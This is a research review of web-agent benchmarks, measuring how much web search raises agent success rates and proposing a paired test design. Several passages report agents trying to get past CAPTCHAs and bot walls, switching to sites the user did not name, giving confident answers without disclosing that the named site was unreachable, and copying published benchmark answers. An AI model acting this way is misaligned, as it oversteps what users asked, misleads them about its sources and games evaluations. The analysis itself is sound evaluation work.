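Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of WebVoyager tasks need only a model's memory or a simple search. Their examples include finding the release date of *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 3*. The 51% is more than three times their estimate.

Fifteen percent of 643 tasks is about 96, while 51% would be about 328. Sampling error can't account for the difference, since even the bottom of the 41% to 61% range is far above 15%. The two figures measure different things. The 15% comes from an audit in which two annotators read all 643 tasks and judged which ones were too easy, while the 51% comes from Xue and colleagues, who ran an agent and counted its successes.

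The audit also used a narrower test, counting a task in the 15% only if it hardly needs the web at all. The search-only agent can open a page and read it, which is enough for many tasks that aren't trivia. For example, Akkil and colleagues kept the lasagna recipe task in their revised benchmark, and a language model can't be relied on to remember a particular recipe's current rating. But a search for "vegetarian lasagna zucchini" could easily return a page that shows both the ingredients and the rating.

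If the search-only agent can do all of the tasks in the 15%, then about 36 of its 51 successes came from tasks like this one. These tasks require the web, and a user might well want an agent to do them, but the agent doesn't have to operate a website. Removing the trivia from WebVoyager, as Akkil and colleagues did, would therefore leave most of these tasks in place.

### Newer search-only tests

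Several newer benchmarks include a search-only test to show that their tasks are harder than older ones. In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer using only the snippets that Google's search service returned, which are the short extracts shown under each result.

The first test used only the tasks that ask for information from two older collections of automatically generated tasks, AgentTrek and NNetNav. The model got 95% right on AgentTrek and 100% on NNetNav. Those scores are probably a little high, because the sample tasks include "Find healthy dinner ideas" and have no reference answer, so a model could hardly get them wrong.

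The model answered 14% of GTA's own tasks correctly. The benchmark's generator picks two related pages and writes a question that requires both, such as one asking for the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair has the higher customer rating. Search snippets rarely contain all the information needed. Huang and colleagues had people check 100 of GTA's reference answers, and the checkers agreed with 87% of them, so some of the model's answers that were marked wrong may have been right.

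The extra difficulty may have made GTA's tasks less realistic. On a scale from 1 to 3, annotators rated them higher than AgentTrek's for complexity (2.35 versus 1.23) but lower for realism (1.53 versus 1.98). The study used only 20 tasks per dataset. Still, designing tasks to defeat a search engine can produce questions that few people would ask.

*BearCubs* (Song, Thai and colleagues, 2025) went further by trying to block indirect routes to the answer. About half of its 111 questions are multimodal, meaning they require images, video, audio or live interaction such as a game. Annotators wrote the questions so that a Google search would not answer them. The researchers then tested text-based agents on the multimodal questions and removed 13 that those agents could solve. OpenAI's Deep Research had answered one of these, about a video game trailer, using a forum comment in which it correctly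 inferred that "Dude" meant the player.

Simple search solved almost none of the remaining questions. GPT-4o, given the titles and snippets of up to ten Google results, answered none correctly, and DeepSeek R1 got 1.8%. Both had done better without search, with 2.7% and 8.1%, although Song and colleagues found that R1 was mostly guessing. When given the snippets, the models usually gave no answer, as GPT-4o did on 107 of the 111 questions.

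Deep Research did far better. It can search repeatedly and read what it finds, but it can't operate a computer as a person does. In the first round of tests, in early 2025, it scored 35.1%, the highest of any system. OpenAI's Operator, which can click and type on any page, scored 24.3%. A later version of the paper revised these figures to 36.0% and 23.4%.

Deep Research's lead came from the text-based questions, where it scored 60.7%. It scored about 10% on the multimodal questions, and the researchers concluded from its trajectories that it was guessing. They had also used Deep Research to find questions to remove, which lowered its score on that half. But 38.5% of its correct answers in the first version relied on secondary sources or no source. It would have scored lower on a benchmark that required answers to come from the source named in the question.

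So a capable search system could beat the browser agents of early 2025 even on a benchmark designed to require interaction. In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent, which can both search and operate a computer, overtook it with a score of 65.8%, including 54.5% on the multimodal questions. ChatGPT Agent tops the BearCubs leaderboard, last updated that month, but is still below the human score of 84.7%.

The search-only results vary enormously between benchmarks:

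| Benchmark | What the agent read | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, information tasks | Snippets | 100% |
| AgentTrek, information tasks | Snippets | 95% |
| WebVoyager | One opened page | 51% |
| Online-Mind2Web | One opened page | 22% |
| GTA | Snippets | 14% |
| DeepShop | One opened page | 7.33% |
| BearCubs | Titles and snippets | 0% to 1.8% |

The agents differ, so small gaps between scores in the table mean little. But the agent that reads only snippets had the two highest scores, even though its job is harder than that of an agent that opens a page. Differences between the tasks must therefore account for much of the range in scores.

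### Why a search-only score is not a search gain

Any task the search-only agent completes can be done without navigating a website. This supports the criticism of WebVoyager, because success on one of those tasks is weak evidence that an agent can navigate unless someone checks its trajectory.

Forbidding search might not lower a web agent's score on WebVoyager by 51 points, because a full agent may be able to do the same tasks by using the site. Most of the tasks that search solved on Online-Mind2Web were easy, and with Google forbidden, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the benchmark's easy tasks and Operator completed 83.1%. These agents could evidently do most of the easy tasks that a Google query could solve, so search would have added little on those tasks except speed.

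The search-only agent's results can also understate how much search helps. A full agent can find an obscure page through Google and then set the filters on it, but the search-only agent can't combine search with navigation. Such a task counts as a failure for the search-only agent even though search made it much easier for the full agent.

*VeriWeb* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring how much search helps, because it tests the same models in two kinds of agent. One has a text-only search tool and can't interact with pages, and the other controls a browser. The benchmark has 302 long research questions, which took people an average of 272.5 recorded steps. OpenAI's o3 answered 6.0% of them completely with the search tool and 6.6% with the browser, a difference of about two questions. GPT-5 did much better with the search tool, answering 9.9% compared with 3.0% with the browser.

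The researchers suggest that extra tools can make planning harder, which might explain GPT-5's result. But the two agents differed in software as well as tools, and each ran only once. The questions also ask for information scattered across the web, so a search tool should do well on them. GPT-5's 6.9-point lead therefore reflects the difference between two agents, one of which couldn't use a browser, rather than a gain from search.

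## How much success rises when search is allowed

The direct way to measure how much search raises success is to run the same agent on the same tasks with search on and with search off, and have the same judge mark both sets. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web or Mind2Web-Live, so it is unknown by how many points the search restriction lowers any particular agent's score on these benchmarks.

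Developers publish ablations, in which they remove or replace one part of an agent and test it again, but these have mostly tested parts other than search. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an agent that scored 97.1% on WebVoyager, and 94.7% after its developers replaced the model that locates buttons and links on the screen. The WebVoyager ablation in *Fara-7B* (2025) tests the system that produced the agent's training data, varying the underlying model and how much of the action history each component sees.

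Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, describe an agent that refuses to leave the target site for a general search engine. They say that without this block a frustrated agent "turns every hard task into a search-engine scrape". That would be a large effect, but they did not measure it, because they leave tests that remove individual components to future work.

### The nearest experiment

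*HyWe* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a paired run. HyWe is a scaffold that lets one model alternate between a search mode, in which it can search the web and read pages as text, and an operation mode, in which it clicks and types in a browser. The model switches modes with an explicit command and keeps the record of its earlier steps.

Their benchmark has 100 human-written tasks that mix finding information with operating a site. Each task comes with a checklist of facts to find and things to do on a page, and a run succeeds only if an automatic judge ticks every item. The researchers ran the same untrained model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with different sets of tools:

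| Tools | Tasks completed | Information items | Operation items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 7% | 73.8% | 15.8% |
| Browser only | 26% | 57.6% | 47.8% |
| Both, in separate modes | 28% | 74.8% | 43.7% |
| Both, under one prompt | 11% | 36.9% | 15.8% |

Adding a search mode to the browser raised success by two tasks in 100, which could easily be luck. Even if the two setups differed on only two tasks and search did better on both, two such differences would favor the same setup half the time if search had no effect.

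On the checklist items, the model with search found many more of the facts but completed slightly fewer of the operations. A run that found its facts but failed an operation still counted as a failure, which is probably why finding many more facts raised overall success so little.

The browser-only runs lacked the search tools, but the model could still open Google in the browser unless a rule forbade it, so this comparison isn't quite a test of the search restriction. The tasks were designed to require both searching and browsing, so search should help more here than on tasks written for a single site. The two-point gain is therefore some evidence against a very large gain elsewhere, at least for an untrained model of this size.

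### Do agents that search more gain more?

Cai and colleagues then trained the model on recorded runs that combine the two modes, along with a set of runs that only search. The trained model switched modes on 99% of the 100 tasks, up from 40%, and its success rate rose from 28% to 47%. It also switched more often and scored higher on the two older benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Switched modes, before and after training | Success, before and after training |
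|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 37.3%, 93.7% | 51.7%, 59.0% |
| WebVoyager | 20.8%, 87.9% | 76.8%, 88.3% |

The training led the model to search more, but it also made the model better at operating pages. On the 100 mixed tasks, its completion of operation items rose from 43.7% to 68.8%. Cai and colleagues report no run of the trained model with search switched off, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from the extra searching.

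*OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long engineering tasks, offers a cleaner comparison, though in another field. It ran the same models with and without web search and found no measurable average effect on the score. With the default prompt, the agents seldom searched. On five of the tasks, it also told two models to research earlier work. Nearly every run then used the web, but there was still no measurable effect.

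A review of 363 runs that used the web suggests why. Retrieved material changed the final product in 110 of them, and the reviewers thought it had helped in 72 and hurt in none. But of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final product, the same model also produced 132 in runs without web access, so it could often have managed without search. Similarly, search may help a web agent less on sites it can already navigate than on sites where it fails.

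### What the search-only result implies

The search-only test puts limits on the gain for a simple kind of agent that chooses, for each task, either to navigate the named site as usual or to do what the search-only agent did. Mostafa and Saha's agent works somewhat like this. Its classifier sends factual look-ups to a component that only searches and fetches pages, and sends bookings to the browser.

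Let $n$ be the agent's success rate when it navigates, $s$ the success rate of search alone, and $o$ the share of tasks that both methods solve. If the agent always chooses a method that works when there is one, its success rate is $n + s - o$, and its search gain is

$$G = s - o$$

The gain is zero if navigation already solves every task that search solves. It is largest, at $s$, when the two methods solve entirely different tasks, which is possible only if $n + s$ is no more than 100%. On Online-Mind2Web, $s$ is about 23% after weighting for difficulty.

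SeeAct, an open-source agent from 2024, and OpenAI's Operator make useful examples because Xue and colleagues tested both in 2025 with Google forbidden.

| | SeeAct | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success with Google forbidden | 30.7% | 61.3% |
| Smallest gain, with perfect choices | 0 points | 0 points |
| Gain if the two methods' successes are unrelated | 16 points | 9 points |
| Largest gain | 23 points | 23 points |
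| Highest possible score | 54% | 84% |

The third row, $s(1-n)$, is probably too high because a task with an easy answer tends to be easy for both methods, which increases the overlap between the tasks they solve.

Results by difficulty lower Operator's ceiling. Search alone solved nearly half of the easy tasks, or about 41 of the 83 in the benchmark. But Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks by navigating, so it had only 14 easy failures for search to rescue. Search alone would solve about 26 medium tasks and 2 hard ones. Even if Operator had failed all of those, the most it could gain is

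$$\frac{14 + 26 + 2}{300} = 14 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation for Claude Computer Use 3.7, which failed only 8 easy tasks, gives 12 points. For SeeAct, the correction is probably only a point or two, because the published averages imply that the four weaker agents in the study completed about 55% of the easy tasks.

These agents' room to improve was in the medium and hard tasks, which search alone rarely solved. Subtracting the easy tasks from the totals shows that Operator completed about 53% of the medium and hard tasks combined, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 about 43%.

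All of these ceilings share the wide margin of error of the search-only score, and a better searcher would raise them.

### Why the gain could be higher, or negative

A real agent can also use both methods on the same task. In one task from Cai and colleagues, an agent must find the Bible verse that begins "Blessed are the poor in spirit" and its sign-language video on the Deaf Bible site. A search agent found the verse but couldn't play the video. A browser agent got lost in the site's menus and reached its 100-step limit. The trained HyWe agent looked up the verse, switched to the browser and played the video in a total of nine steps.

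For an agent that combines methods, the only certain limit on the gain from search is the share of tasks it fails without search, which is 69 points for SeeAct and 39 for Operator. On the 100 mixed tasks, the untrained model scored 7% with search and 26% with the browser, so it could reach at most 33% by choosing the better method for each task. The trained agent reached 47%, though its training may account for the difference.

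Search can also let an agent complete a task that the named site no longer supports. In one WebVoyager task, the agent must find which company supplies the figures in the Market Data section of BBC News. The BBC closed that section in November 2024, so the agent can't reach it by clicking around the site.

Allowing search can lower an agent's success rate if the agent searches on tasks it could have completed by navigating. If an agent picks search for a random share $q$ of its tasks, the expected gain is $q(s - n)$, which is negative whenever search alone succeeds less often than navigation alone ($s < n$). Always using the search-only method would lower Operator's success rate by about 38 percentage points and SeeAct's by about 8.

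Cai and colleagues describe a task where this seems to have happened. The agent had to build a pirate-themed reward chart for a child on a website, and the checklist had seven items. With only a browser, the untrained model completed five. With both modes available, it gathered information in search mode, never switched to the browser and completed three. With all the tools under one prompt, it completed two, after moving back and forth between browser and search tools five times in ten steps.

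Over all 100 tasks, the version with one prompt scored 15 points below the browser-only version, a gap too large to be due to chance. But the prompt changed along with the tools. After its first step on the reward-chart task, the model called tools without writing any reasoning, so the lower score may be due to how the developers presented the tools rather than to search itself.

### Why subtracting published scores doesn't work

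Without a paired run, a reader might try to estimate the gain by subtracting a score on a test that forbids search from a score on a less restrictive one. Many scores are available. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reran SeeAct and the open-source agent Browser Use with newer models, and *BrowserForge* (2026) lists results for several commercial agents.

| Agent | Online-Mind2Web, Google forbidden | Other Online-Mind2Web scores | WebVoyager |
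|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 42.3% with GPT-5 | |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | | |
| Operator | 61.3% | | 87% |
| Fara-7B | | 34.1% | 73.5% |
| Navigator | | 64.7% or 78.7% | |
| Surfer 2 | | | 97.1% |

Cai and colleagues list Navigator at 64.7% and Google's Gemini computer-use agent at 57.3%, while *BrowserForge* lists them at 78.7% and 69.0%. These differences of 12 to 14 points are unrelated to search, but a reader who took the lower figure from one table and the higher from the other could mistake them for a gain from allowing search.

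Differences between judges may well explain this. Xue and colleagues had several judges mark the same Operator runs. Human judges passed 61.3%, while WebJudge, an automatic judge, passed 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o. *BrowserForge* says that WebJudge-7B, also an automatic judge, scored its table. But the table's 30.0% for Browser Use matches the human judges' figure in Xue and colleagues' study, where WebJudge-7B gave that agent only 24.3%, so the table probably mixes scores from different judges.

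### Operator's 87% and 68.6%

The comparison most likely to mislead concerns a single agent. OpenAI reported that Operator completed 87% of WebVoyager tasks. Akkil and colleagues tested it on Emergence WebVoyager, which enforces the named site, and it scored 68.6%. It would be easy to read the 18-point gap as the benefit of being free to search, but much else differed between the two tests:

| | OpenAI's WebVoyager result | Emergence WebVoyager |
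|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The original 643, minus an unknown number | 535, with easy tasks replaced by harder ones |
| Site | Implied by the start URL | Named in the task and enforced |
| Dates | Fixed in the original tasks | A set number of days ahead |
| Judging | Unknown | People, with written criteria for each task |
| Location | Unknown | A US internet address recommended |
| CAPTCHAs | Unknown | Human help, or a repeat run |

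Some of these differences are large on their own. Pham-Dinh and colleagues raised one agent's WebVoyager score by nine points just by dropping blocked, impossible and outdated tasks, and OpenAI also dropped tasks. Operator's score on Online-Mind2Web changed by ten points depending on the judge. Dropping tasks and changing the judge could together produce an 18-point gap even if search had no effect, although nobody knows whether they did.

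Removing the trivia questions probably explains little. If Operator had answered all of the roughly 15% of tasks that Akkil and colleagues consider too easy, it would have scored about 85% on the rest, only two points below its published figure. The harder tasks that replaced them would have lowered its score further, but human help with CAPTCHAs should have raised its score on the newer benchmark.

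Akkil and colleagues don't report how many of Operator's runs completed the task on the wrong site. That count would show how many points Operator lost on those runs because of the site rule, but it wouldn't measure the effect of banning search engines, which is a different rule.

### A paired design

A proper test would run one agent on every task with search allowed and again with it banned, keeping the two runs close together and using the same model, scaffold, location, step limit and judge. A coin toss would decide which condition goes first for each task, because websites change and the first run may trigger bot checks that affect the second. Pham-Dinh and colleagues dealt with this on Online-Mind2Web by allowing only one run on a site at a time and waiting two minutes before the next.

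Search saves steps, so a tight step limit will tend to make it look more valuable. In a pilot study on another set of tasks, Cai and colleagues found that a search agent solved 29% within four steps and a browser agent solved 6%. The test would be worth running at two step limits.

A third condition could allow search but require the agent to finish on the named site. Comparing its success rate with the rate without search would show how much agents gain from using a search engine to find pages on that site. Comparing it with the rate under unrestricted search would show how much they gain from doing the task elsewhere. In every condition, the developer should block pages that publish the benchmark's answers.

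The comparison has to include every task, even those on which the agent never searched, because agents may search mainly when they are stuck. An agent that hardly ever searches, like claude-code on the easily read sites that Finder and colleagues studied, would correctly show almost no gain.

Let $b$ be the number of tasks the agent completes only with search, and $c$ the number it completes only without. With $N$ tasks in total, the search gain is

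$$\hat G = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

The exact McNemar test depends only on the $b + c$ tasks whose result changed between conditions. If search made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Suppose an agent completes 184 of 300 tasks without search and 204 with it, completing 40 tasks it had failed and failing 20 it had completed. The gain is 6.7 points, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.01. If the same two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.09, so pairing makes the test much more sensitive here.

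Reporting $b$ and $c$ separately is also more informative than reporting only the gain. A gain of 20 tasks could mean that the agent solved 20 more tasks with search and lost none, or that it solved 60 more and lost 40. In the second case, the agent is choosing badly when to search and could gain far more.

The number of tasks needed depends on the gain $\delta$ that the researchers want to detect and on the share of tasks $\psi$ that change result between conditions. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

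$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.842\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Pham-Dinh and colleagues used the McNemar test to compare versions of their own agent, and their results suggest plausible values for $\psi$, the share of tasks whose result changes. On 280 Online-Mind2Web tasks, adding a planner raised success by 3.9 percentage points (p = 0.16), which implies that about 51 tasks, or 18%, changed result. A similar calculation for one of their WebVoyager comparisons gives about 30%. Allowing or banning search might change the results of more tasks or fewer.

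| Share of tasks that change result | Tasks needed to detect 5 points | Tasks needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 |
| 20% | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 |

If allowing search changes the outcome on 20% of tasks, a comparison on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web can reliably detect a gain of about seven points. That would be enough to detect the 16 points that SeeAct might gain, and only just enough to detect the 9 that Operator might gain.

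Repeated runs help because some tasks change result by luck. *Mind2Web 2* sets a precedent by running each system three times on every task. If $V_T$ is the variation in the true gain between tasks and $V_L$ is the variation due to luck, then $r$ runs per condition give the estimated gain a variance of about

$$\frac{V_T + V_L / r}{N}$$

If 20% of tasks change result and luck accounts for half of the variation, three runs per condition would cut the number of tasks needed to detect a five-point difference from 626 to about 414. Each additional run would reduce that number by less, because repetition can't reduce the variation between tasks.

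That calculation treats the tasks as a sample from all the tasks that users might set. If the question is only how much search adds on these 300 tasks, $V_T$ drops out, and two runs per condition would be enough to detect a five-point difference.

Testing agents both with and without search is affordable. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a cost of $171 for one run of SeeAct with GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web and $1,577 for one run of Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, three runs in each condition would cost roughly $1,000 for the first agent and $9,500 for the second.

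## Which agents turn to search, and when

A search restriction changes what an agent does only if the agent would otherwise have searched, so its effect on a ranking depends on which agents search and when. Few published studies count searches, and some studies of agent trajectories can't because they disable search. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which traces where in a run six web agents go wrong, disabled Google search and movement between websites to keep the test consistent. The most useful counts come from agents that answer questions about companies and from agents that run into a blocked site.

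### How often agents search

The largest count comes from Finder and colleagues, whose agents answered three customer questions about each of 1,056 businesses. Each question included the business's web address. One was about the available subscriptions and their prices, and the other two were about features and setup. Four agents answered every question three times, for 37,927 runs in total.

In one study, agents searched the web more when sites were harder for them to use, with the mean number of searches per run rising from 1.8 on the easiest sites to 4.5 on the hardest. The study scored each site from 0 to 1 on how well it serves agents, using checks such as whether its text is available without running JavaScript and whether its bot controls let agents in. It paired 528 businesses that scored at least 0.65 with 528 that scored at most 0.50, matching them on industry and on how well known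 they were.

That average hides enormous differences between agents:

| Agent | Model | Search service | Searches per run, easy sites | Searches per run, hard sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openclaw | GPT-5.4 mini | Tavily | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| eve | GPT-5.4 | Tavily | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| claude-agent-sdk | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| claude-code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.1 | 0.3 |

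Every agent searched more on the hard sites, 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as on the easy ones, but openclaw alone accounts for about 70% of the increase in the average. The other three agents averaged 0.6 searches on easy sites and 1.0 on hard ones, so 4.5 searches is far from typical.

Answers for hard sites also relied less on the business's own pages. A language model split each finished answer into sections and labelled the source of each. For easy sites, 22% of the answer came from other sources, compared with 42% for hard sites. The 42% includes 7 to 10 percentage points from the answering model's memory, so about a third of the answer came from elsewhere on the web.

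The study's four authors all work for Ora, which two of them founded, and Ora supplied the site scores. Ora's *Build the future of the agentic web* describes a business that stands between companies and the agents that visit them, so Ora gains if companies believe that hard-to-read sites drive agents away. Ora has since raised $75 million, according to Globes' *Ora raises $75m to redesign Internet for AI agents* (2026).

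The search counts are probably less open to bias from this interest than the study's claims about which businesses agents recommend, because the counts come from logs and need no judge. Ora also has no obvious stake in whether openclaw searches more than claude-code. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not match the sites on how much information they publish. A company that blocks agents may also put less information online, in which case an agent would have to search elsewhere even if it could read every page of the company's site.

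The results may not apply to web agents. These agents fetched pages as text, and most agents that do so don't run JavaScript by default. An agent with a real browser could read some of the sites that led these agents to search.

### What agents do when a site blocks them

Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserArena*, tested five models in the same scaffold, Browser Use, on 220 tasks that each asked for something "on Expedia". They chose the travel site because it reliably stopped their agents with a CAPTCHA. An automatic judge, o4-mini, then read the record of each run and marked which of 14 ways around the block the agent had tried. Two of them matter here:

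| Model | Searched Google for other links to Expedia | Switched to another site |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.5% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7% | 15.5% |

Of the models tested, o4-mini searched Google on the most tasks (all 220) but switched sites on the fewest (11). Instead, it tried other ways to reach Expedia's content, such as the mobile version of the site (59% of tasks) and Google's stored copies of its pages (45%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched on 170 tasks and switched sites on 132. A ban on Google would therefore have affected o4-mini on the most tasks, while a rule that agents must finish on the named site would have ruled out more runs by Claude than by any other model.

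These figures cover one blocked site and models from early 2025. The judge also graded runs by the model it was built on. The agents had to find their own way to Expedia, so some of the searches may have happened before they were blocked.

Anupam and colleagues also gave the five models 100 trivia questions that named no website. The agent went to Google in 428 of the 500 runs and answered directly or opened Wikipedia in only 10. The other 62 runs failed. Search was evidently the normal first step for these questions. In 26 of its runs, Llama 4 opened Google's website and typed the query there instead of using the scaffold's search command, so removing the command would not necessarily have stopped it from searching.

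Mostafa and Saha likewise report that SuperBrowser falls back on search when a site frustrates it, but they give no counts.

Agents also change sites on tasks that end in an order, a booking or an application. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 153 such tasks on live websites. They inspected 40 tasks that were hard for every model and found a recurring pattern they call "wrong-platform drift". Agents used DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead of Uber Eats, and LHH instead of the job site Hired. In one case, a rental application on Zillow became a contact message on viewit.ca.

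The paper doesn't report how many runs drifted in this way. It does give causes for 26 failures by the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight involved an anti-bot wall, but none was attributed to a change of platform. The strongest agent may therefore be less prone to drift, though 26 failures is a small sample.

In one of the Zillow runs, the agent left the site without using a search engine, so a ban on search engines would have made no difference. The model, GLM-5, had to find a one-bedroom apartment in downtown Toronto and apply for it on Zillow. The site required it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. The agent tried holding the button, opening the rentals page directly and sending artificial mouse and touch events, but none of these worked. It then went straight to another rental site, viewit.ca, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box there and stopped.

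Agents can also leave the test websites by following links. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) describes tests on self-hosted websites, one of which collects links to other pages. An agent that opened a popular thread there could end up on the live internet. Counting searches would miss both ways of leaving.

### The model, the scaffold and the site

An agent might search because of how its developers trained the model, what tools and instructions the scaffold provides, or what obstacles the site presents.

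The Expedia test is good evidence that the choice of model affects how often an agent switches. All five models used the same scaffold on the same site, yet switching ranged from 5% to 60% of tasks, far too wide a spread to be chance. The conditions were not perfectly equal, because DeepSeek R1 can't process images and so worked without screenshots. In Cai and colleagues' HyWe experiment, training led a model to switch between searching and browsing on nearly every task, which shows more directly that training can create the tendency.

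Newer models also seem to look more things up. Finder and colleagues gave the same 90 questions to seven OpenAI models, with web tools available but optional. GPT-4.1 drew 52% of its answers from memory, while GPT-5.6 drew 14%. The models presumably looked some answers up on the business's own site, so the trend doesn't necessarily mean that newer models leave a named site more often.

Models may also differ in how they respond to a CAPTCHA. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested agents on sites with various bot defences. Claude's Chrome agent refused to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, and agents built on Claude sometimes cited safety guidelines when they refused. ChatGPT Agent sometimes tried the researchers' other test sites when a different check blocked it. An agent that won't or can't solve a CAPTCHA has to stop, ask for help or go elsewhere, and developers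 influence that choice through training and instructions.

Xue and colleagues found that even when Google was forbidden, weaker agents relied too much on keyword searches, while Operator made better use of filters. Asked to find the lowest-priced Samsung or LG monitor between 27 and 32 inches with a 4K IPS display, three agents each typed a single loose query. The agents presumably did most of their keyword searching in websites' own search boxes. The three open-source agents in the study all ran on GPT-4o, so the habit could come from that model. Xue and colleagues give examples of the habit but no counts.

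How easily an agent can search depends on its scaffold. Browser Use offers "Search Google" as one of 24 actions, and SuperBrowser's classifier sends some tasks to its search component before the agent has opened a page. Instructions can matter just as much; in OWE-Bench, web use jumped after a change of prompt.

A scaffold can also keep an agent from looking for another source. *SCOPE* (2025) reports more than 180 instances in which an agent used up its retries on a blocked site without trying another source. In that system, one agent searched the web, another operated the browser, and a third assigned them work. The browser agent had a limit of five steps and no search tool. Some of the failures may have occurred because it could not search for an alternative when it met a block.

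The scaffold's share of the difference between openclaw and the other agents is harder to determine. On easy sites openclaw searched almost six times as often as eve. Both used Tavily, so the search service can't explain that gap, but openclaw ran a smaller GPT-5.4 model than eve, which might. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenClaw, but they gave it a browser with actions such as clicking, typing and opening an address. A search rate measured on one configuration of a scaffold may not hold for another.

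The best evidence on whether obstacles lead agents to search comes from Finder and colleagues, whose four agents all searched more on the hard sites, which blocked them about twice as often as the easy ones. But search rates differed much more between agents than between easy and hard sites. Openclaw searched about 20 times as often on easy sites as claude-code did on hard ones.

To separate the three causes properly, researchers would need to run several models in at least two scaffolds, on blocked and unblocked versions of the same site. They could base the sites on Elnaffar and Rashidi's two versions of one shop.

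### Why frequent searching doesn't show that search helps

The gain from search is $d\,(e - n_L)$, where $d$ is the share of tasks on which the agent leaves the site, $e$ is its success rate on those tasks, and $n_L$ is the success rate it would have had on them if it had stayed. Counting departures gives only $d$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched sites on 60% of the Expedia tasks, so $d$ is 0.6. Expedia was blocking the agents, so $n_L$ was probably close to zero. If Claude succeeded on 80% of the tasks it took elsewhere, leaving raised its overall success rate by about 48 points; if it succeeded on 10%, the gain was about 6 points. If the benchmark requires the agent to finish on Expedia, the gain is zero in either case.

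Anupam and colleagues suggest that o4-mini is better than the other models at getting past CAPTCHAs because it tries a wider range of methods. But an agent might also try many methods because none of them is working, and the paper doesn't report how often each method worked.

Correlations between searching and success have the same weakness, because agents often search when they are already struggling. The ClawBench runs show this pattern for actions in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones, and the medians for Gemini 3 Flash were 45 and 74. Many of the extra calls were repeated attempts to get past an obstacle, so the difference doesn't show that the agents would have succeeded by doing less.

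*LongSearchEval* (2026) compared eleven measures of search activity with two outcome scores across 1,600 trajectories from 16 models. The strongest rank correlation was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, so how much an agent searched barely predicted how well it did. Search may have had no effect, but the result could also mean that search helped on some tasks and was a sign of trouble on others. Because the benchmark tests web search itself, the study has no comparison with search turned off.

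Finder and colleagues' accuracy results show that leaving a site can have very different consequences for different agents. The table breaks down their like-for-like comparison by agent, giving the share of requested facts that the answers got right:

| Agent | Built from the business's site | Built partly or wholly from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| claude-code | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| claude-agent-sdk | 48.4% | 36.1% |
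| openclaw | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| eve | 46.1% | 48.4% |

The second column also includes answers for which the agent retrieved nothing. The agent that searched least lost the most accuracy. The differences for openclaw and eve were small enough to be due to chance. These two also read far more text per run, which may be why they could make up for the missing pages. But the agents chose when to leave, so the table can't show what would have happened if they had stayed.

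### When another site's answer fails the user

Finder and colleagues found the largest difference in accuracy on pricing questions. In answers built from the company's own site, 60.4% of the requested facts were correct, compared with 36.9% in other answers. There was almost no difference for setup questions (23.9% and 23.5%), because agents rarely found the relevant documentation either way.

When agents built answers from sources other than the company's site, the usual problem was missing information. Across all questions, a quarter of these answers contained none of the requested facts, compared with 6.7% of answers built from the company's site. The share of facts that were wrong was only two percentage points higher, at 6% compared with 4%.

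Users may not realise that an agent never read the site they asked about. When an agent could not get any further on a site, it answered anyway about 99% of the time. Only 16% of all answers about businesses with hard-to-read sites disclosed that the agent could not access the business. In one run, the software company HashiCorp's site blocked the agent twice. The agent then made seven searches, ended up on the blogs of two competitors, and gave a confident answer. Competitors' blogs are poor sources for a buyer researching HashiCorp.

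Changing sites can do more harm when the task involves an action. A rental application on Zillow goes to the landlord of a particular listing, and a message on viewit.ca doesn't replace it. A user who asks for Uber Eats may have an account or credit there, and may not want to give DoorDash an address and card number. ClawBench's safety mechanism also depends on the agent using the expected site. It blocks the specific final request that a human annotator identified for each task, so it wouldn't block an order on a different site. Zhang and colleagues checked 464 other requests that looked like possible commitments and found none that caused an irreversible side effect of this kind.

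An agent can often let the user decide whether a substitute is acceptable. In another ClawBench task, GPT-5.4 had to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle but couldn't operate the calendar. It stopped, explained that it was blocked and offered to use a different scheduling site. The benchmark counted this as a failure, as it did when GLM-5 abandoned Zillow without asking.

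## When search finds the benchmark's own answers

An agent asked for a lasagna recipe from Allrecipes has still found a recipe if it takes one from a food blog. But if it copies the answer from a published list of the benchmark's tasks, it may not have looked at any recipes, so its success doesn't show that it can do the task on any site.

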